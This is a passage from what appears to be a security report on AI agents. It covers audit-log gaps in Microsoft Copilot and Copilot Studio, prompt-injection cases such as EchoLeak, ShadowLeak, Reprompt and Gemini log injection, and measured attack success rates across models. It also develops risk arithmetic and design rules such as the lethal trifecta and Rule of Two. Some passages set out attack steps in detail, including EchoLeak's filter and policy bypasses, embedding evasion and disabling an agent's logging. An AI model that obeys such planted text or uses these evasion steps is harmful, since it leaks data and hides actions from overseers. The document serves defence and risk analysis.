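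He reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although according to its tracking page Microsoft was still trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* confirms the date of the fix and adds that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already revealed the flaw in August 2024. Microsoft had apparently left it open for about a year.

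Microsoft did not assign the flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that many companies use to track security flaws in their software. It told Korman that it assigns CVEs to fixes in security releases "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that Copilot would update automatically. When he objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". Korman concedes that this second reason matches the policy, though he disagrees with the policy. On a 14 August call, Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers.

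Microsoft's reasoning would make sense if the flaw's effects had ended with the fix, but records from before 18 August could still be incomplete. A customer who did not know that might take a missing entry as proof that nobody had opened a file. Korman points to organisations under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which may rely on Microsoft's log to meet their obligations. Although these customers did not need to install anything, they had old investigations and compliance reports to reconsider.

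The number of missing records is unknown. Korman saw the fault occur both by chance and on request, which suggests it was not rare, but he could not see other customers' logs, and Pistachio sells security products. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident with economic, reputational and human-rights harms. Its explanation is labelled "AI generated", and the listing does not establish that anyone used the flaw to hide a theft.

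Office 365 IT Pros independently tested the fix by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or including it as a reference. The audit record still listed the files. A company can repeat this test on its own system in a few minutes. Microsoft's current documentation defines AccessedResources as references to all resources that Copilot accessed in response to a request, which is the behaviour Korman had expected in July 2025.

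### Changes to the agent itself

An attacker who can edit an agent may be able to change what it logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the events to appear in the audit log. Four kinds of documented event did not appear: changing the agent's authentication, changing the settings of its detailed activity log, sharing the agent and publishing it.

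Together these omissions could have hidden a theft from start to finish. Someone with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement, turned off its detailed log, published the modified agent and then questioned it anonymously from outside. Copilot creates interaction records only for signed-in users, so the anonymous conversation would have left none. Datadog showed that this was possible but did not report an actual case.

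Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025, and by mid-October it confirmed that all four events were being logged. In November, two of them no longer appeared consistently. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, which Datadog still observed. Datadog sells monitoring tools, but others can easily repeat its test by performing each action that the log should record, waiting a day and looking for the entry. The November result is a reason to repeat the test even after it succeeds.

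### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

Many companies monitor their own networks for outgoing data. This works when the agent or the employee's browser connects from inside the network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which the data left from OpenAI's servers instead. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks and that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. An attacker emailed the user hidden instructions. When the agent later read the inbox, it followed the instructions and sent private information to the attacker.

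The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data out from there, so the network log at the user's company had nothing to record. Earlier demonstrations had relied on the user's device loading an image, which such a log could have recorded. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The mail service's audit log might have shown ChatGPT reading the inbox, but the user had connected it for that purpose.

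SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw. ThaiCERT's *ShadowLeak Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates Radware's report to 18 June 2025 and the fix to early August. Company logs still have this blind spot wherever an outside provider runs both the agent and its web access. According to a Microsoft white paper, rival assistants similarly read a customer's SharePoint files on behalf of a signed-in user and process them on outside systems. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that comparison, but its description of where the processing happens fits what Radware found.

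Only the provider can log such an agent's outgoing connections, so a customer needs the provider to record and share them. Even then, a list of destinations helps only if the data went to an address that looks unfamiliar. But researchers have sent data to an expired domain that Salesforce's software still trusted.

### Instructions that arrive after the opening prompt

The opening prompt can be a poor guide to what an agent was told to do, though some companies keep users' prompts and treat them as that record. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that worked against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a link to the real Copilot site, which opened with a prompt the attacker had written. That prompt directed Copilot to the attacker's server, and the server's replies contained the next instructions.

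The server could base each reply on what Copilot had already disclosed. If the first answers revealed the victim's line of work, the server could request something more specific. An analyst reading only the opening prompt would learn that the session had contacted an outside server, but not what the attacker had asked for or received. Varonis adds that monitoring software on the victim's device would miss the later requests, and that the exchange could continue after the victim closed the chat.

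Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published its account in January 2026. The Hacker News reports that the flaw did not affect businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot. SearchLeak, a later Varonis finding, affected that enterprise product. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, rated it critical and gave it a CVE, which is consistent with the distinction Microsoft had drawn for Korman.

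To see instructions that arrive mid-run, a company needs to log the input to every model query, including tool results. OpenTelemetry's field for this input is the chat history on each span, which is among the fields that are off by default. A log of only what the user saw may miss these instructions, because the model reads some text that the user never sees.

### Whose name goes in the log

Even a complete list of actions can leave doubt about who took them. Suppose Weber and nine colleagues use the support assistant on the same morning. If it works through a shared service account, the mail server's log lists "support-assistant" as the sender of every email. To connect one email to Weber, an analyst has to match its time against the application log, which may be hard if two runs overlap by a few seconds.

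If the assistant acts under each employee's name instead, the log line for an email it sent may be identical to the line for an email Weber wrote himself. Weber could face questions about an action the assistant took because of a customer's ticket. He could also blame the assistant for something he did himself, and the log would not show which of them did it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot avoids this confusion by giving its actions a separate record type. When Copilot opens a file for an employee, the log records a Copilot interaction under the employee's name instead of the ordinary file-access event. Korman considers this the right design, but an analyst who searches only for ordinary file access will miss everything the employee read through Copilot.

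A more general solution is a token that names both parties. RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, defines how software can obtain one:

1. Weber signs in, and the assistant's software receives a token that represents him.
2. The software sends this token to the company's authorisation server, along with a second token that proves the assistant's own identity.
3. The server checks whether the assistant may act for Weber and, if so, issues a new token.
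4. The new token gives Weber as the subject and puts the assistant in a separate field, "act", short for actor.
5. The mail server reads the token and can log that the assistant sent an email on Weber's behalf.

The standard calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user and doesn't show the receiving service that software is acting. If the assistant hands part of the task to another agent, the token can list the earlier actor inside the "act" field. That history is for information only. The standard bases access decisions on the token's main claims and the current actor, so a suspicious name earlier in the chain does not change the decision.

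A delegated token improves the log only if the receiving service records both the subject and the actor. It does not solve the confused deputy problem, because the customer who planted the paragraph is neither of them.

### What European law will require

Most companies choose what an agent logs, but the EU AI Act sets a minimum for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it performs in use. The Act lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

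Providers and companies that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The original start date was August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

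An assistant that answers refund questions would probably fall outside the high-risk class. A company with an assistant that screens job applicants would have to decide whether "events" includes the text the model read, since the Act does not expressly require logging prompts or tool results. It would also have to check its retention settings, because Microsoft's default of 180 days is a few days short of six months.

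## How each source of text gives an attacker a way in

An attacker has to get text into the support assistant's context before they can hijack it. The customer did this by filing ticket 4182. The same paragraph could have arrived in an email or a shared file, and it could also arrive through web pages or server logs if the company later lets the assistant read them. Companies usually add such sources one at a time to make an assistant more useful, and each one lets another group of people write text that the model will read.

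### Seven channels

The main channels differ in who can write to them and how long planted text lasts:

| Channel | Who can write to it | How the text reaches the context | How long it stays | Would a filter on the chat box see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Employees, and anyone who gets them to paste text or click a prepared link | The software adds it when the employee sends it | For that conversation | Yes |
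| Mail and tickets | Anyone who has the address or the web form | The agent opens the message or finds it in a search | Until someone deletes the message | No |
| Retrieved documents | Employees, and outsiders with access to shared folders | A search returns matching passages | Until someone edits or removes the document | No |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment or listing | The agent opens the page or a search tool returns its text | Often a year or more | No |
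| System logs | Anyone who can send the server a request | Staff ask a model to explain or summarise the entries | Until the log's retention period ends | No |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | The software loads them along with the developer's instructions | As long as the server stays connected | No |
| Stored memory | The agent, which may save text from any other channel | The software loads it in later conversations | Until someone deletes it | No |

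Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, gives an invented example of an attack that a chat-box filter misses. A team tests what users can type into its support bot and scans the bot's answers for passwords and personal data. An attacker who can write to the knowledge base adds a document with hidden instructions. When someone asks an ordinary question, the filter correctly lets it through, and the bot retrieves the document.

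Even text in the chat box can come from an attacker. In the Reprompt attack, a prepared link filled in the prompt. A filter could have checked that prompt, but not the instructions that the attacker's server sent later.

Few attackers can plant text in tool descriptions, the channel that Log-To-Leak used, because they have to control a connected server. But if an agent loads every description, the planted text is in its context on every run, whether or not a search matches it or someone opens a message.

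The position of text in the context may also matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that models are more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context. Tool results often appear there, after the developer's instructions and the employee's request. They consider position a contributing factor, not the cause of the weakness.

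### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email. It named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers only a company's own employees, but it searches their mailboxes, and anyone can write to those. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each step to the defence it got past:

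1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read like a request to the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets the email through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot's search returns the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive information from its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
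4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A security policy blocks unfamiliar sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allows, and the service passes the data on.

The employee had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, but did not have to open it or click anything. A short email would match only a few questions, so Aim Security wrote a long one with sections on onboarding, personnel questions, leave and other subjects, and repeated the instructions in each section. Retrieval systems often split long texts into passages and compare each passage with the question, so the email could be retrieved for questions on many topics.

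Microsoft filtered the right channel, but the filter still failed. Requests to colleagues are normal in business mail, and Ravia notes that good examples of real injections for training a classifier are scarce. The support assistant would pose the same problem, because customers write tickets to ask for things.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. The employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image, and no sign that an outsider's email had influenced it.

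Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a single email can be enough, but it doesn't show how often such emails arrive.

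A company could keep outside mail away from the model. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, though this makes Copilot somewhat less useful. An assistant whose job is answering customers would lose too much of its usefulness under such a restriction.

### Getting a document retrieved, and then obeyed

A planted document works only if the search returns it for a question that someone asks and the model then follows it. PoisonedRAG, an early attack from 2024, used a separate part of each planted text to meet each condition. One part matched a chosen question, and the other led the model to a chosen answer.

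Whether a document store is safer than a mailbox depends on how many people can write to the sources its search covers. Copilot searched mail, files and chat history, so the EchoLeak email could appear beside internal documents. If the support assistant's file search also covered a folder where customers upload attachments, every customer could add to its document store.

An attacker can also mislead the search itself. Many retrieval systems represent the meaning of each passage with a single embedding and return the passages closest to the question. Ravia describes adding random characters to a text and swapping some letters for symbols. The text stayed readable, but its similarity to the original fell as low as 0.7 in one widely used OpenAI embedding model. That was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. An attacker could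 use such variants to spread copies of one instruction across many subjects. Aim Security did not need this technique for EchoLeak and could not have tuned it, because the company did not know which embedding model Copilot used.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports an experiment that measured retrieval and obedience separately. The document store held server log entries, and five small open models had to summarise the security problems in them. One or more entries contained a planted instruction, and the attack aimed to get the attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for reporting the problem. Attack success, averaged over the models, was as follows:

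| Entries in the batch | One planted entry | One entry disguised as a security event | Several planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% (always retrieved) | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% (always retrieved) | 1.2% (always retrieved) |

Across all 2,250 runs, 362 attacks succeeded, or 16.1 percent. In two of the four conditions where no attack succeeded, the search never returned the planted entry, so the model did not receive it. In the other two, the model received the entry every time but did not follow it. A company that tested only the final answer could conclude that its model resists the attack when the search had simply missed the entry, and a change to its search settings might then expose the company to the attack.

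Repeating the planted entry did not reliably help the attacker. It raised the success rate from 0 to 14 percent in batches of 50 but cut it from 60.4 to 13.6 percent in batches of 10. The project's suggested explanation for the drop is that models may have treated the repeated text as noise. Larger batches also helped the defender in this test, but an analyst who narrows a search to a few suspicious events gives the model a small batch, which is where the attack worked best.

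The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to current products, because the models were small and old and their instructions contained no warning about commands inside log entries. The average also varied by model, from 2.4 percent for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Logs that attackers can write to

An attacker can often put text into a server's logs just by making a web request, whereas mail or documents require an address or some kind of access. The request includes a field called the user agent, in which the sender's software normally identifies itself. The sender chooses the text in this field, and servers commonly copy it into their logs.

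Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes an attack through this field on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for customers of its cloud service. Tenable, a security company, sent a test server a request containing instructions, and the text went into the log. A researcher playing the victim then asked the assistant to explain the log entry. The assistant's summary included a link to a fake page for stealing passwords. The victim would have seen the planted instructions only by expanding a section with further details.

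The attacker needed no account. According to Tenable, the server only had to be reachable over the network, even if its access rules would not let the attacker use it. An attacker could send the same text to many companies' servers and wait for someone at one of them to ask about the logs. A general question, such as why an application was failing for some users, could also lead the assistant to read the log entry.

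Tenable thought an attacker could have gone further by having the assistant look up weaknesses in the customer's cloud settings and put them in a link. Tenable did not demonstrate this.

Security staff have good reason to give logs to a model, since there are too many entries to read and models summarise well. But when staff ask about suspicious activity, the most relevant entries are often ones an attacker caused, so removing all text from strangers would also remove much of the evidence. An agent's own traces have the same problem. If a company logs the model's full input to investigate attacks, it also stores any planted instructions, and a second model that summarises those traces will read them.

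Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and on 5 March 2025 Google announced a fix that stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links in log summaries. The fix closed the route Tenable had used to reach the victim, but it did not stop strangers from getting text into the log or prevent the model from reading that text.

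### Text that waits for a later conversation

Some assistants save facts about a user and load them in later conversations. Text planted in that memory can remain there after the conversation in which it arrived. Tenable demonstrated something similar with a version of Gemini that used a person's search history to personalise its answers.

In one attack on Gemini, the victim visited a malicious website, where a script added searches to the victim's search history. These searches were instructions for the model, split over several entries because long ones did not work. When the victim later used Gemini, the model followed the instructions and put the victim's saved information into a link. The data reached the attacker only if the victim clicked the link. Google withdrew the vulnerable model and strengthened the feature that used search history.

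A search history differs from a memory that the agent writes for itself, but in both cases the delay between the visit to a malicious site and the leak makes the leak hard to trace. An investigator who reads the whole conversation in which the leak occurred will not find the visit, because it happened earlier. Unless each saved item has a record of where it came from, the investigator can trace the leak only as far as the memory.

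### What researchers found on public web pages

Web pages are the one channel where outsiders can count planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* covers about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its software searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and two reviewers checked the matches, grouping similar ones. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. More than half of the original matches were harmless, such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

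Eight per million is a minimum because the search would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording or in languages other than English, and the archive contains few pages that require a login. A site could also show its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page.

Site operators wrote 80.6 percent of these instructions, people posting content such as job listings wrote 17.6 percent, and the remaining 1.8 percent came from users' comments and similar posts. Many were meant to keep AI systems from copying a site or to expose automated visitors. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, and only 13 of those tried to extract data. Those 13 mainly targeted customer-support agents, which are more likely than web crawlers to have access to something worth stealing.

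Text planted on web pages tends to stay there. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection at that time. About 87 percent of the injections in the combined collection were invisible to human visitors, who were therefore unlikely to notice or report them.

In a similar study published in April 2026, Google searched several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for known phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, guidance for AI summaries and instructions to keep agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands meant to delete a user's files. Most of these malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google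 saw few of the advanced methods that security researchers had published.

Google reported a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute count or rate, so the rise could be from a very small base. Three months is also too short to establish a lasting trend.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested whether instructions like these work by giving 13 models 100 affected pages to summarise, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent for plain text and 1.1 percent for the page's HTML code. The code often shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. Errors also account for part of the difference, because the longer HTML version exceeded some models' limits and about a fifth of the HTML runs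 ended in an error.

### Adding the channels together

Let $p_i$ be the chance that channel $i$ puts hostile text into the context during one task. The chance that this channel is clean is then $1 - p_i$. If the channels are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is the product of those terms, so:

$$P(\text{hostile text present}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With five channels at 1 percent each, this is $1 - 0.99^5 = 0.049$, or 4.9 percent per task. A sixth channel at 1 percent would raise it to 5.9 percent. One badly exposed channel raises the total more than several low-risk ones. If one of the five were at 20 percent and the others stayed at 1 percent, the total would be about 23 percent.

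The model does not obey everything it reads. If it obeys 1 percent of the time, the chance of a successful attack in one task is about 0.049 × 0.01 = 0.00049. Over 100 tasks, the chance of at least one success is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00049)^{100} \approx 0.048$$

About 4.8 percent of 100-task periods would therefore include at least one successful attack. The 1 percent figures are illustrations, and a company would need its own records to estimate the real rates.

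The channels are rarely independent. A customer might put the same paragraph in a ticket and an email, or an employee might copy a ticket into the knowledge base. When hostile texts tend to appear together, the chance that a task contains at least one falls below 4.9 percent. It would be only 1 percent if all five channels were always hostile in the same tasks, and it could never exceed 5 percent, the sum of the five channels' individual chances. For channels within a single task, assuming independence usually overstates the risk and can understate it only slightly.

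Dependence between tasks matters more. Suppose that in 4.9 percent of periods a planted document enters all 100 tasks, and the other periods contain no hostile text. The average exposure per task is unchanged. The share of periods with a successful attack falls to about 3.1 percent, because $0.049 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 0.031$. But an affected period has a 63 percent chance of a successful attack and may have several. A company could go months without an incident and then have a cluster of them.

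An attacker who has chosen a target can also raise the odds of success by repeating the attack. Someone who files 100 tickets puts hostile text into 100 tasks, and if the model follows that text 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one attempt works is again 63 percent. Averages from the public web, where eight pages in a million contain an injection, are a poor guide to the risk for a company that an attacker has targeted.

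These attacks require hostile text in the context, but its presence does not guarantee success. The model ignored the planted entry in many runs of the log experiment, and the EchoLeak attack would have failed if the browser had refused to load the image. If an attack succeeds, what it can reach depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

### How often current models obey

Model developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are the most detailed of those discussed below. VentureBeat covers the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and its article *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the May card for Opus 4.8. For Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the rates after 15 attempts, and TechFeed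 adds those for a single attempt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report independent figures from a public tracker by Gray Swan, an AI safety company.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
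| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.2% |
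| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The setting can matter more than the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards, but the same model was far easier to hijack when it controlled a graphical interface. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, most of the protection came from Anthropic's extra safeguards, which a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have.

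Anthropic's latest browser result is much better. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is strong evidence of progress against those attacks in Anthropic's own software. A few attacks still worked in the card's Gray Swan test, which is broader, with 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of graphical interfaces.

Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would almost guarantee at least one success, yet the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent. Apparently, nearly all attacks fail in some scenarios, while others take only a few attempts. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can exploit it again, so the average understates the danger in those scenarios.

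If the model in the earlier calculation obeys hostile text 0.2 percent of the time, Opus 5's single-attempt rate, instead of 1 percent, the share of 100-task periods with a successful attack falls from 4.8 to about 1 percent. A company running 10,000 tasks a day would still expect about one successful attack a day if 4.9 percent of its tasks contained hostile text. Few companies are likely to face that much hostile text, but a low rate per attempt isn't enough to rule out an incident.

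The widest differences are between models. Gray Swan found open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, generally more vulnerable than closed ones. It says it funds its public evaluations itself, although it developed some of its new tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron had the worst result. The tracker may not use the same attacks as the test in Anthropic's card, so the small gap between Opus 5 and the two Gemini models means little, but the gap between 2.3 and 94.3 percent is far too large for different attacks to explain.

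OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered only known attacks through connectors. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, attributes the newer model's 97.13 percent score to OpenAI. That would mean about 2.9 percent of attacks succeeded, but the score can't be ranked against the others without the number of attempts and the kind of attack.

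Fixed test sets underestimate how often attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a model to find new attacks after OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

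## How added tools and permissions enlarge the possible damage

The hijacked run on ticket 4182 exposed one client's contract prices, but the customer could have asked for material from any mailbox or folder in the company.

### Blast radius as reachability

Blast radius has a simple definition in terms of graphs. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorisation in agents, describes it as the set of all resources that a subject can access in a permission graph. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) draws such systems with users, agents, tools and document databases as points, and an arrow wherever a request or information passes between two of them. Its graph records what has happened. To find a blast radius, an analyst draws an arrow for everything the permissions allow and asks which points someone could reach from the hijacked agent $s$:

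$$R(s) = \{v : \text{a path of arrows leads from } s \text{ to } v\}$$

An analyst can work this out in four steps:

1. List the agent's tools and what its account may do with each one.
2. Add every other agent it can call, with that agent's tools and access.
3. Look for passwords, keys and tokens in the data found so far, and add the systems they open.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears.

For the support assistant, the list starts with every ticket, mailbox and company file, and every email address in the world. Step 3 can add systems the assistant has no tool for. If an old email contains a database password, the assistant can't log in to the database, but it can send the password to an attacker who can.

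A tool counts toward the possible damage even if normal tasks never use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) therefore treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of access are much more dangerous than others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The support assistant has all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker needs untrusted content to instruct the agent, private data to steal, and an outside channel to receive it.

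GitHub's MCP server, an example Willison gives, had all three properties of the trifecta. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. MCP also encourages users to mix tools from different makers, so a company can complete the trifecta by combining servers that each lack part of it.

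According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave, as Google did when it stopped its cloud assistant from displaying clickable links. He considers the possible routes almost limitless, because any web request, image or link can carry data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the company must have another reliable check. The two lists differ mainly in the kinds of harm they cover:

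| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | [A] Untrusted input |
| Access | Private data | [B] Private data or sensitive systems |
| Action | Communication with the outside | [C] Communication with the outside, or any change of state |
| Harm covered | Data theft | Data theft and harmful changes |

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. Its developer could drop [A] by letting it process only mail from trusted senders, or drop [B] by running it where it has no private data. The developer could also restrict [C] by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

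In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomes the addition of state changes, because the trifecta covers only theft. He soon added that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark untrusted input combined with state changes as safe, because this pair can do harm without any private data. Suppose the support assistant could read tickets and issue refunds but had no access to mail or files. It would satisfy the rule, yet an attacker could still plant a paragraph in a ticket to make it pay out money.

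Meta describes the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences and as a supplement to least privilege. The rule still needs least privilege alongside it because it treats each property as either present or absent. An assistant that can read one folder and an assistant that can read every folder both have [B], although a compromise of the second could expose far more files.

### Counting the ways to steal data

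A theft path needs one untrusted source, one sensitive read and one action that carries data out. With $u$ sources, $r$ reads and $o$ ways out, the number of paths is:

$$P = u \times r \times o$$

Suppose the company builds its support assistant one tool at a time. The table uses invented figures of 100,000 files, 400,000 emails and 20,000 customer records:

| Tool added | Sources | Sensitive reads | Ways out | Theft paths | Items within reach |
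|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets, file search and sending mail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Mail search | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 500,000 |
| Web browser | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 500,000 |
| Customer database | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 520,000 |
| Posting to a public forum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 520,000 |

Mail search counts as both a source and a sensitive read. The browser brings in text written by strangers and can send data out in the address of a page it requests. For simplicity, the table lists tickets only as a source and the database only as a sensitive read, though each could be both.

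The number of paths rises from 1 to 27, but the accessible data grows only by what each new tool can read. Adding the browser triples the number of paths. It exposes no more documents, but it gives an attacker another way to steal those already exposed, so a company that monitors only outgoing mail would miss a theft through the browser.

The extra paths mainly add combinations to review. Checking the seven tools separately isn't enough, because the danger can lie in how they connect. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes the typical mistake, in which text from an email or document passes into a messaging or export tool without any check on the destination. An attacker can then use that connection repeatedly.

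Removing every source, every sensitive read or every way out brings the count to zero, since 3 × 3 × 0 = 0. A support assistant has to write to customers, so a company would usually have to restrict that way out instead of removing it. A count of zero rules out only theft, so an agent that cannot send anything may still be able to delete files.

### Why a path is not a probability

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for ones that could form part of such paths. They had a language model sort the tools by their descriptions, ran the suspicious ones, and had three people review the results. They confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7 percent, were usable in this way. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. A few could do more than one of these.

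The usable tools came from 370 servers, but only two servers had all three abilities. A company that approved servers one by one could reject those two and still end up with a complete theft path by combining the others. The true number of usable tools may be higher, because about 30 percent of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain.

In theory, those tools combine into 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million, theft paths. A company is exposed only to the paths whose tools it connects, and many of those would rarely work. Zhao and colleagues built ten paths and attacked each one ten times in Cursor, a coding application, with automatic execution turned on. Of the 100 attacks, 36 succeeded. Nine paths leaked data at least once, and the number of successes per path ranged from zero to eight.

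In the most reliable attack, the model fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. In the attack that never worked, the model was supposed to fetch a web page, look up a work plan and leak it through the name of a folder in an online music collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that it was harder to get the model to use a series of tools that had little to do with each other.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. The tests used the same web page, file and email path for all three models, with three versions of the planted text in several applications. DeepSeek R1 leaked the data in 45 of 60 runs, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not leak it in any of their 75 runs each. If the runs were independent, zero leaks in 75 runs would still be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4 percent, and a more elaborate attack might succeed more often.

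### Broad credentials

Companies often give agents more access than any one task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task calls for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers are tempted to provide many tools and broad credentials from the start because agents are valuable for handling varied requests.

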